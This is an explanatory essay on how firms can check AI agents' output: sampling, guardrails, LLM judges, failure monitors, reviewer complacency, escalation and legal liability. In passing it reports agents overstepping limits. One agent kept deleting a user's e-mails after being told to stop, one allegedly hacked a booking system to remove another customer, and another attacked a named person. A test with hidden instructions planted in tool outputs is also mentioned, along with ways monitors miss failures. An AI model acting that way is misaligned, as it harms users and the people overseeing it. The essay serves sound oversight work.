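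These limits depend on how many replies the reviewer reads and hardly at all on their share of the total. The travel firm gets 120 messages a day, so a 2% sample would be two or three replies a day, and collecting 300 would take about four months. The firm might well change its terms or its model in that time, which would make the earlier replies weak evidence about the later ones. A small firm therefore has to read a much larger share to learn the same amount. Reading 300 replies at three minutes each takes fifteen hours.

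All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong reply she reads. If she catches only half, the error rate could still be 2% even when she finds no errors in 300 replies.

### Checking where mistakes are likely or expensive

The reviewer can find more errors with the same effort if she knows which kinds of replies contain the most errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 replies concern refunds and contain 80 of the 100 errors. If all 200 replies she checks are about refunds, she finds about 16 errors instead of two.

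If the reviewer checked only refund replies, she would never see the 20 errors in the other 9,000 replies. And if refunds turned out to be no riskier than anything else, she would find only about two errors. It is safer to check perhaps 150 refund replies, which would find about 12 errors, and 50 randomly chosen other replies, where an unexpected problem can turn up. The company should also record the two sets of results separately, because 12 errors in 150 refund replies is an 8% error rate for refunds, not for all of the agent's work.

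The consequences of an error matter as much as its frequency. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time that AI saves, describes an experiment in which checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every draft saves time if more than 4.5% are wrong (27 divided by 600 minutes). The travel firm can apply the same calculation to refunds. If a three-minute check costs £1 in staff time and a typical refund error costs £90, checking every refund saves money once more than about 1.1% are wrong. For errors of £900, the threshold is about 0.1%. Including lost customers and legal costs would lower both thresholds.

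The same study tested how well a reviewer can guess where an error is, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. When the model could look up only one line of a faulty draft, it found the planted error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a line chosen at random. It found 48% of the errors with three lookups and all of them with nine. Each number of lookups was tested on only 25 faulty drafts, so the gain over chance with one lookup is about four drafts. The study acknowledges that these results are not evidence about human reviewers.

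### Stopping an action before it happens

A guardrail is an automatic check that can block an agent's action or send it back before the program carries it out. Unlike a reviewer who checks a sample, it can examine every action, including payments.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on office work. Suppose an agent has to put a supplier meeting in an adviser's calendar for Thursday at 14:00. It should check for conflicts first, but it goes straight to the tool that creates the event. The program holds this call and passes it to the guardrail, along with the conversation and the list of available tools. The guardrail detects that the agent skipped the conflict check and tells it so. The agent runs the check, finds another meeting at 14:00 and looks for a different time. If the agent's call still fails after two retries, the guardrail blocks it permanently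 and alerts a person.

The researchers built three guardrails, one each for skipped tools, missing or unsuitable inputs, and unnecessary calls. They describe these as rule-based, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes each judgment, so the guardrails can also be wrong.

The test has 580 scenarios in six areas: customer service, e-mail, calendars, finance, business intelligence and internal knowledge. In 182 of them, the tools return problematic output, such as incomplete data or a hidden instruction to the agent. The best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 74.8 overall without guardrails. Calendars were the hardest area, with no model scoring above 62.0. Scores were much lower on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 82.3 when a task needed one round of tool calls and 51.2 when it needed seven. The models are from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

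In the set-up that Naik and colleagues examined most closely, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios and passed 429 without guardrails. Guardrails turned 30 of the failures into successes (19.9%) and wrongly blocked two of the correct runs (0.5%). They raised the scores of all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's. A firm that has told its agent always to check the calendar first should therefore also have a program enforce the rule.

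Four out of five failures remained, though. One probable reason is that these guardrails run only when the agent proposes a tool call. If an agent tells a customer that it has opened a dispute but never calls the dispute tool, the guardrails have nothing to intercept. Skipped calls made up nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and more than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's.

When errors are rare, even this low rate of false alarms can mean that the guardrails block more correct replies than they fix wrong ones. About a quarter of the runs in the test failed. At the company with 10,000 replies and 100 errors a day, the same rates would mean that the guardrails fix 20 wrong replies and block 46 correct ones. That may still be worthwhile, since a wrongly blocked reply means a short wait and a few minutes of somebody's time, while a wrong refund costs money. But the test produced only two false alarms,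 so the true rate could plausibly be below 0.1% or above 1.5%.

Seven of the eight authors work for Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents. This gives them a reason to find that such systems need extra checks, although they tested the guardrails on a different company's software. A more serious weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the results. A guardrail and a grader that run on the same model tend to miss the same errors. At least two human annotators approved each scenario, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

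The travel firm's £180 refund would probably pass all three guardrails, because the agent looked up the booking and the terms, gave the payment tool valid inputs and made no unnecessary calls. A simple program that calculates the correct amount would stop the refund, but the firm would still need something that can read the accompanying e-mail.

### What an LLM judge can grade

An LLM judge can read every e-mail, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it has to decide. The judge that Naik and colleagues used agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 cases. Laban and colleagues got much worse results when they tried out judges for their test of repeated document edits. GPT 5.4's ratings of 9,851 edited documents had a correlation of 0.634 (1 would mean the same ranking) with the scores from their own comparison programs. The correlation fell to 0.474 among documents of about the same length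 as the original, where a judge can't just notice that text is missing.

Laban and colleagues conclude that general-purpose measures, including this judge, capture at most 25% of the variance in their scores. The 25% limit holds for the documents of similar length (0.474 squared is about 0.22), but the figure for all the documents is about 40%. GPT 5.4 was still the best of the general methods they tried. It typically rated damaged documents too highly because they looked so much like the originals.

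The judge in the agent test had an much easier task than the judge in the document test. It had the correct sequence of tool calls and a list of what a good answer should contain, and it only had to decide whether the run passed. The judge in the document test had to rate from 0 to 100 how far the meaning of a document several pages long had changed. One wrong amount among hundreds of ledger entries is easy to miss, and it is hard to decide how many points to deduct for it. The travel firm could ask a judge whether an e-mail promises anything about other bookings, which resembles the easier task. Checking whether the price list is still right resembles the harder one, and a program that compares the rows would do it better than a judge.

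Even for the easier job, agreement with people is a weak measure. If 99% of replies are correct, a judge that approves everything will agree with a careful person 99% of the time and catch no errors. With only sixty cases, the real agreement could also be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. A deployer needs to know separately how many wrong replies the judge catches and how many correct ones it flags.

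Suppose an LLM judge catches 93% of the wrong replies and flags 7% of the correct ones. At the large company it would flag 786 replies a day, of which 93 are wrong. Blocking all 786 would annoy many customers who were about to get a correct answer, and reading them would take a person 39 hours. But a reviewer with time for 200 checks could choose them at random from the flagged replies and find about 24 errors, instead of the two they would expect from a random sample of all replies. An LLM judge that is too unreliable to make decisions can still be useful for choosing what a person reads.

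The choice of judge also matters. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested language models that review answers and send them back for revision. A model that reviewed its own work found the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Only a reviewer from a different model family produced a significant gain. That reviewer needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Self-review did little harm mainly because the answering model kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that the reviewer had rejected. It changed the other three, and all three became wrong.

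Different systems also catch different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The experiment did not measure false alarms, which also add up when a firm combines several systems.

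All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. A judge would have the same trouble with a refund e-mail that fails to mention a free date change, unless a written criterion requires it to check for that option.

### Before, during and after a run

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can predict that a run will fail while it is still in progress, using 660 recorded runs from the customer-service test τ-bench. They scored each warning method by the chance that it rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing gets 0.5, and set 0.70 as the bar for an early warning. No method reached 0.70 after a quarter, half or three-quarters of the run, or even with the complete record.

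Some methods met the threshold on programming runs, partly because failed runs tended to be shorter. In customer service, run length was a very weak indicator of failure.

These methods mostly measure the form of a run, such as how many steps it has and which steps use earlier results. They don't compare its content with the company's policy. The travel firm's agent makes the same five tool calls whether it refunds £90 or £180, so a monitor of this kind probably wouldn't detect a difference. The result is a good reason to distrust a general alarm for odd-looking runs, but not a check that compares a specific action with a specific rule.

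Before an agent runs, an auditor can only inspect its setup. Zhao and colleagues tested whether software can spot tools that an agent has but doesn't need. A language model scored 0.695 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, while flagging every tool scored 0.601. A person can check a handful of tools in a few minutes. The agent that writes the newsletter, for example, doesn't need the refund tool, and removing it prevents the agent from issuing a refund by mistake.

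In a separate set of 126 failed runs, GPT-5.5 identified the step that caused the failure 45% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so 45 to 50% of the time. These rates are for models that were told each run had failed. Anyone tracing a wrong answer to its source, such as an old refund page, should therefore treat a model's diagnosis as a suggestion and check the record.

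### How carefully people check

Automatic checks leave many cases to people, who are not reliable checkers either. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) studied what they call AI complacency, the tendency to neglect checking an AI system's output, in six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 retail employees. The tasks resembled support-desk work. In one, an AI-written refund report left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. In another, an AI-made clinic schedule ignored a doctor's request for a break.

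The researchers told some participants to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look. In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable were more complacent. In an experiment with social media posts, each additional point of complacency raised the odds of accepting a post with false opening hours by about 75% and the odds of accepting one with a false shipping offer by about 60%. Complacency had no clear effect on whether people accepted the two correct posts.

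In that experiment, the instruction raised people's sense of accountability only from 5.63 to 6.07 points. By the study's estimate, this would lower complacency by about 0.13 points, so just announcing that reviewers are responsible is unlikely to change much.

Working conditions made more difference. In the refund experiment, low accountability was most strongly associated with complacency when the procedure was complicated and the participant had other urgent tasks. When only one of these conditions applied, or neither did, the link was too weak to establish. In the scheduling experiment, complacency made people less willing to check when they believed they were part of a team, but not when they worked alone. This happened even though the team version warned them that mistakes could disrupt everyone's work. The team result resembles the case of the newspaper supplement with the invented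 books, where each organisation relied on another to check.

In a further experiment, on warranty claims, complacent participants were more inclined than others to trust a wrong output when the company judged them by whether they followed the procedure, but not when it judged them by the result. A company that counts how many replies each reviewer has marked as checked may therefore encourage complacent reviewers to trust wrong replies. It would do better to reread some of the approved replies and count the mistakes.

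The participants were role-playing in a short online task, but a real reviewer who reads AI drafts for months may become more careless or more skilled. Evidence from actual workplaces is mixed. In a newsroom study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists used an AI tool to turn articles into short videos. The editor found 15 major errors in the results, including 11 that the tool had introduced and the journalists had accepted before filming. These figures cover only the errors that got through, so they don't show what share the journalists caught.

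Clinicians seem to be harder to satisfy. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians answered 919 messages and started from the AI draft in 58% of cases. They kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in fewer than half of those cases. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, found that nearly all drafts needed editing and that the time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details add to doctors' editing work. Heavy editing shows that clinicians are reading the drafts, but much of it may concern tone and length, so it doesn't show that they find the dangerous mistakes.

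AI agents may be harder to supervise when they rarely make mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI tool that made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. A reviewer whose agent is wrong 1% of the time reads about a hundred replies for each error, so she has little to keep her suspicious. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't test error rates that low.

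A company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as Litvak did with the psychology papers. If it adds 20 replies with known mistakes to the review queue and the reviewer finds 12, she catches about 60% of errors. If she also finds six real errors in her sample, the company can estimate that the sample contained about ten. The planted errors also give her something to find when real errors are rare. The company has to make sure that no planted reply reaches a customer.

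Asking reviewers well-chosen questions can help too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task. Some had to answer short questions about the plan before they could accept the draft. Questions about hidden assumptions reduced undue reliance on the AI the most, and they didn't make the work more tiring. But participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a method. For the travel firm, a good question might be which year's terms the refund assumes.

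### Handing a case to a person

A reviewer with 200 replies to read at three minutes each has ten hours of work. If her employer gives her four hours, she will either skim all 200 or read 80 properly. The company should have her read 80, selected by risk, because skimmed replies count as checked in the statistics and create false confidence.

She also needs the authority to act on what she finds. If three refunds in a row rely on old terms, she should be able to switch off the refund tool without waiting for a manager. The switch has to work outside the language model. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her e-mails after she told it to stop, but an agent can't use a tool that the surrounding program has disabled.

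A rule that escalates only refunds above £200 won't alert anyone to an incorrect £180 refund. It is better to trigger escalation on facts that a program can check, such as a refund that differs from the amount due under the current terms. A customer's objection is another useful trigger. Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and anyone who compared it with the airline's published rule could have seen the mistake.

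While a case waits for a reviewer, the action should stay on hold, and the customer should get an honest message saying when a person will reply. If the system instead pays a refund automatically after an hour without an answer, a case that arrives at ten at night will go through with no review. Some cases can't wait until morning, such as that of a traveller stranded at an airport. For those, the company needs somebody on call or a cautious step that the agent may take alone.

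The person who receives the case must be able to judge it quickly. In the guardrail system that Naik and colleagues built, the alert includes the full history of the interaction and all the guardrail's objections. That is thorough, but a reviewer with three minutes should first see the proposed action, the rule that stopped it and the relevant facts. The booking details and terms should come directly from the firm's records. If the agent writes the summary itself, it may repeat the mistake that caused the problem, and the reviewer will approve a refund based on the wrong terms.

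Too many escalations can be as bad as too few. If the LLM judge sent all 786 flagged replies to one person, she would soon be approving them without checking them properly. The company can reduce escalations by raising the threshold for harmless mistakes and by turning repeated decisions into rules. For example, once someone has decided how much to refund a family when one of four travellers falls ill, the agent should apply that decision to similar cases instead of escalating them.

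Somebody also has to be willing to make decisions. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh passed comments on its work to its operator, but the operator usually sent them straight back to the agent.

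## Who answers for an agent's output in law

The operator of that agent also stayed anonymous, which a business with customers can't easily do. Regulators and courts have so far mostly treated what an agent tells people as the conduct of the business that deployed it. They have been less clear about how much checking the business must do beforehand and how it may share the loss with its supplier.

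### An agent treated like an employee

In its guidance of 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority tells British businesses that they answer for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". This holds even if another company designed or supplies the agent, so a travel firm can't send a customer who got the wrong refund to its software supplier. The guidance explains how the regulator applies existing consumer law to agents, but creates no new duties.

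The regulator expects a business to test its agent before launch, monitor it afterwards, keep a person involved and correct problems quickly, especially when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers and can be fined. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets the maximum fine at £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so a small firm's maximum is more than 10% of its turnover. The travel firm would probably not be fined anywhere near £300,000 for a few wrong refunds.

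In one of the guidance's examples, an agent processes refund requests. Someone with appropriate experience should "regularly review" its exchanges with customers, checking in particular whether its decisions reflect the nature of each request and the right time limits and amounts.

The travel firm's £180 refund would fail that check, but it probably didn't break consumer law, because the customer got more than the firm owed her. The regulator would care more about a customer who received £45 instead of £90, or about the newsletter that advertised free cancellation. Reviewing large refunds protects a firm's own money, but to comply with consumer law the firm also has to review refusals and small payments.

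"Regularly review" probably doesn't mean checking every decision. In the example, the reviewer discovers that the agent is "not always" applying a returns policy, which people find out by looking back over past cases, and then refines its instructions. The phrase "human in the loop" is the best evidence for a stricter reading, since it often means that a person approves each action before it takes effect. But the same passage refers to "regular human oversight", which frequent sampled review can provide. If the firm's agent decides ten refunds a day, a wrong rule affects 70 customers before a weekly review and about 900 before a quarterly one.

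The comparison with an employee is less helpful for deciding how much to check. Few employers read every e-mail an experienced clerk sends, but an agent that misreads the terms may repeat the mistake in every customer's case, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only the cases she handles. Careful review also doesn't cancel the firm's debt to an individual customer. If the agent underpaid her by £45, the firm still owes her £45.

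### Labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act deals with whether people know they are talking to an AI system or reading its text. Its first paragraph requires that people be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The rule is meant for cases like that of Cursor's support bot, which signed its e-mails "Sam".

This duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops a system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A firm that buys a finished support agent can expect the supplier to have built in the notice, but one that commissions an agent and runs it under its own brand may itself be the provider. The Act can also apply to a British firm if people in the EU receive its agent's output.

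The rule on published text, in the fourth paragraph, requires the deployer to disclose when AI has generated or altered text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Disclosure is not required if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The travel firm's holiday offers are probably not a matter of public interest, but an article about new border rules or a wildfire near a resort probably is.

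Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July, did not postpone them.

The Act does not define human review. The words "has undergone" suggest that the review must come before publication, so reading a sample of last month's articles would not cover the ones that nobody read. It is less clear how thorough the review must be. A sensible reading is that the reviewer must at least be able to understand the text and stop it. Otherwise, if the travel firm's agent wrote an article in German about a rail strike, an employee who knows no German could approve it, and the firm would need no label as long as it took responsibility for the text. That would make the exception almost meaningless. It is harder to say whether the reviewer must also check the facts. An editor who reads only for style would have approved all ten invented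 books in the newspaper supplement.

Neither a label nor the exception settles who is liable for a false statement. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, cites the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content as support for limiting providers' liability, because the code doesn't treat providers as having written everything their models generate. This inference is weak, since a code about labels doesn't need to settle who is liable for a false accusation.

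The Act's stricter rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, grading students or deciding on public benefits, as well as safety components of certain products. Most agents that write newsletters, answer refund questions or book calls are not high-risk, so the Act doesn't require a person to oversee them.

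Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on the job it does. The high-risk list includes systems that allocate work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits, so it could cover a scheduling agent that gives the most promising calls to the advisers with the best record. It could also cover a bank's support agent that assesses on its own whether a customer can afford a higher credit limit. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

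### Google's own words

In January 2026, people who searched Google for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam" got an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the combination. The summary began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices", and then described subscription traps and demands for money that customers had already paid.

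The system had apparently mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention Verlagshaus24. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the German publishers' and booksellers' association stated in an affidavit that the companies had no connection.

Lawyers for the publisher and a subsidiary complained by e-mail on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search eight days later still produced a similar text. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The ruling is sometimes dated 9 June, which is the date of an early news report.

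German courts have long treated an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to what other people publish, so it has to act only when someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges instead held Google directly responsible, because the AI Overview contained a new conclusion in new wording, followed by advice on what to do. Google had chosen to offer the system, and nobody else could influence its algorithms. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies, so the publisher couldn't have sued the pages' owners over the claim.

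That last point is the most convincing part of the judgment, but it leaves some doubt about how far the ruling extends. If an AI Overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a newspaper, the victim can sue the newspaper. The judges' other reasons would still apply to Google, but there would be less need to hold it directly responsible.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can open the links to check. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if others could disprove it with more research. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. They also noted that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar argument from Air Canada.

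Even users who open the links in an AI Overview may often be unable to tell a correct answer from an invented one. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that AI Overviews were right 91% of the time. But for 56% of the correct answers, the linked pages didn't support the summary.

The ruling doesn't require Google to have people read every summary. The judges left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, since Google had received one. But once Google receives a complaint, it must compare the summary with its sources, even if the error isn't obvious. The judges mentioned "control mechanisms", so a program might be able to do some of the checking.

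Careful testing would not have protected Google from the injunction, because this kind of claim doesn't depend on fault. The judges say so in the German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), but the remark is missing from the English translation. Damages in German law normally require intent or negligence, so a company's testing and review would matter in a damages claim, as they could have in the Air Canada case.

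Google said on 12 June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). No decision on the appeal seems to be public as of early December.

A Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich ruling. In LG Berlin II (2026), it rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI-generated search content on imitations of its scents. By Grünecker's account, the judges reasoned that users see such a summary as a digest of other people's websites and that the search company only supplies the technical framework. Grünecker thinks this is closer to how AI search works. That is fair for a summary that follows its sources, but not for the Munich case, where the central claim appeared in none of the sources. The two cases also fall under different laws, so higher courts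 could uphold both.

### A clinic's chatbot and its supplier

The travel firm could not rely much on the Berlin reasoning, because its agent answers questions about the firm's own prices and terms. A closer case concerns Aesthetify, a German company run by two doctors. In April 2025 someone asked its website chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, although neither doctor has that qualification. A consumer association sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such claims.

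Aesthetify said a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false statement about the two doctors. The judges still held that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to talk to patients, not a third party, and that the company also had to answer for its contractor. After the complaint, Aesthetify quickly fixed the problem by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. The judges took this as evidence that the company controlled the chatbot and could have made the change before launch, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications.

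Leaving the chatbot unchanged would have been worse, even though the outcome may seem to punish Aesthetify for fixing the error, because each further false answer could have misled another patient. The lesson for the travel firm is to test obvious questions before launch, such as how much a customer gets back if she cancels four days ahead. The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible for errors that a user provokes with leading questions.

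DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as holding the doctors liable, but CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the company as the defendant. The ruling was not final when CMS described it, and the judges have allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees the Munich and Hamm rulings as converging with earlier ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg. That reading is plausible for a company's own chatbot but too confident for AI search. Vetrugno doesn't discuss the Berlin decision, and the claimant in Frankfurt lost after the court found that the summary wasn't false.

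### Who bears the loss in the end

A customer can usually claim from the firm she dealt with, and the firm may then try to recover the money from someone else. Suppose the travel firm's supplier changes the agent's search settings overnight. The agent starts using last year's terms and promises 300 customers a full refund if they cancel. They book because of this promise and later cancel, and the firm loses £27,000 because it has to pay each of them £90 more than its current terms allow.

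How much the firm can recover from the supplier depends first on their contract. Software suppliers often cap their liability at the fees for a set period. If the firm pays £200 a month and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most £2,400. English courts can set aside an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but the firm would have to risk the cost of a lawsuit to find out whether a court would do so.

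The supplier may also ask why last year's terms were still among the firm's files. If the firm forgot to delete them, both companies contributed to the error. The firm will need records of which documents the agent used and when the settings changed, and the supplier may be the only one with them. Access to these records is much easier to agree on when signing the contract than after losing £27,000.

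Insurance may cover some of the loss, but when an agent repeats the same small mistake many times, the policy's definition of a claim can matter more than the amount of cover. Suppose the firm must pay the first £1,000 of every claim. If the 300 refunds count as one claim because they share a cause, the insurer pays £26,000, but if they count as 300 claims of £90, it pays nothing.

Claims against the maker of a defective product are less useful for office errors. *Insuring emerging risks* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) describes product liability as strict, so a seller can be liable without having been careless, but the rule it describes covers injuries. New EU rules extend product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refund that is £90 too low.

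Individuals who use agents for personal errands are in a different position from firms. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. The user may never have imagined this, but anyone who asks for a place in a full class should expect that someone else may lose theirs.

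British law on self-driving cars is a possible model. A policy brief from the European think tank interface points out that the law protects users who have no effective control over the car, and shifts responsibility to manufacturers and software developers. The car's insurer compensates the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever else is liable. This model would suit people who buy a finished personal assistant and can't change much about it. It would suit the travel firm less well, because the firm chooses which documents its agent reads, which tools it has and how much it may pay out.

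### The case for making deployers pay

In *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. They point out that a company is liable for false summaries by writers it employs and must honour contracts its representatives sign. If it could avoid these obligations by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its staff. They accept that their proposal would make some uses of agents unprofitable.

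The estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second is too high because it assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on that number. A firm that keeps the savings from its agent and leaves customers to bear the consequences of its errors has little reason to pay for checks.

California adopted part of this position in AB 316, a 2025 law. According to DLA Piper, the law bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault, so a deployer and its supplier can continue to blame each other.

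It is harder to justify making a small deployer pay for an error it had no practical way to prevent. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what an AI system will do. The travel firm can't retrain the model, but the developer could correct a fault for thousands of firms at once. If contracts protect the developer from almost all claims, the travel firm pays and the developer has little financial reason to correct the fault.

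But the customer has even less control than the firm. She didn't choose the agent and probably doesn't know who made it. The firm can at least remove the refund tool or have a simple program calculate the amount, and it benefits from the hours the agent saves. It should therefore compensate her. The objection is a good argument for limiting how much of the loss suppliers can leave with small deployers, but not for leaving it with the customer.

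According to Axios, a core dispute is whether the firm should pay even if it took reasonable precautions. For small losses like a wrong refund, making the firm pay regardless (strict liability) has a clear practical advantage, because a customer who has lost £90 can't afford to investigate how the firm tested its agent. For large and unusual losses, there is a stronger case for considering what the firm could reasonably have done, because a single unforeseeable error could otherwise bankrupt a careful business.

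### When an employee gets the blame

Having to pay for an error doesn't mean being to blame for it. A reply to the forum post *We should push for no fault liability* gives the example of a dog that bites someone. The owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be absurd to treat him as if he had bitten the person himself.

Companies can forget this distinction when an employee has approved an agent's output. Suppose a reviewer has four hours to check 200 refund replies, and her screen shows last year's terms as current. She approves a refund that is £45 too low. The customer's claim is against the firm. In theory, English law allows an employer to recover such a loss from a careless employee, but employers rarely try. The reviewer is more likely to get a warning or lose her job.

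Whether she deserves this depends on what she could have done. She had just over a minute for each reply and the wrong information in front of her, so even a conscientious person would probably have missed the error. The reporter at Ars Technica, however, could easily have checked the quotations, but his illness is a mitigating circumstance.

The Competition and Markets Authority expects the business to choose reviewers with appropriate experience. If the travel firm asks somebody who knows no German to approve its German letters, it can't reasonably blame her for a mistake in one of them, because the manager who gave her the job knew, or should have known, that she couldn't read them.
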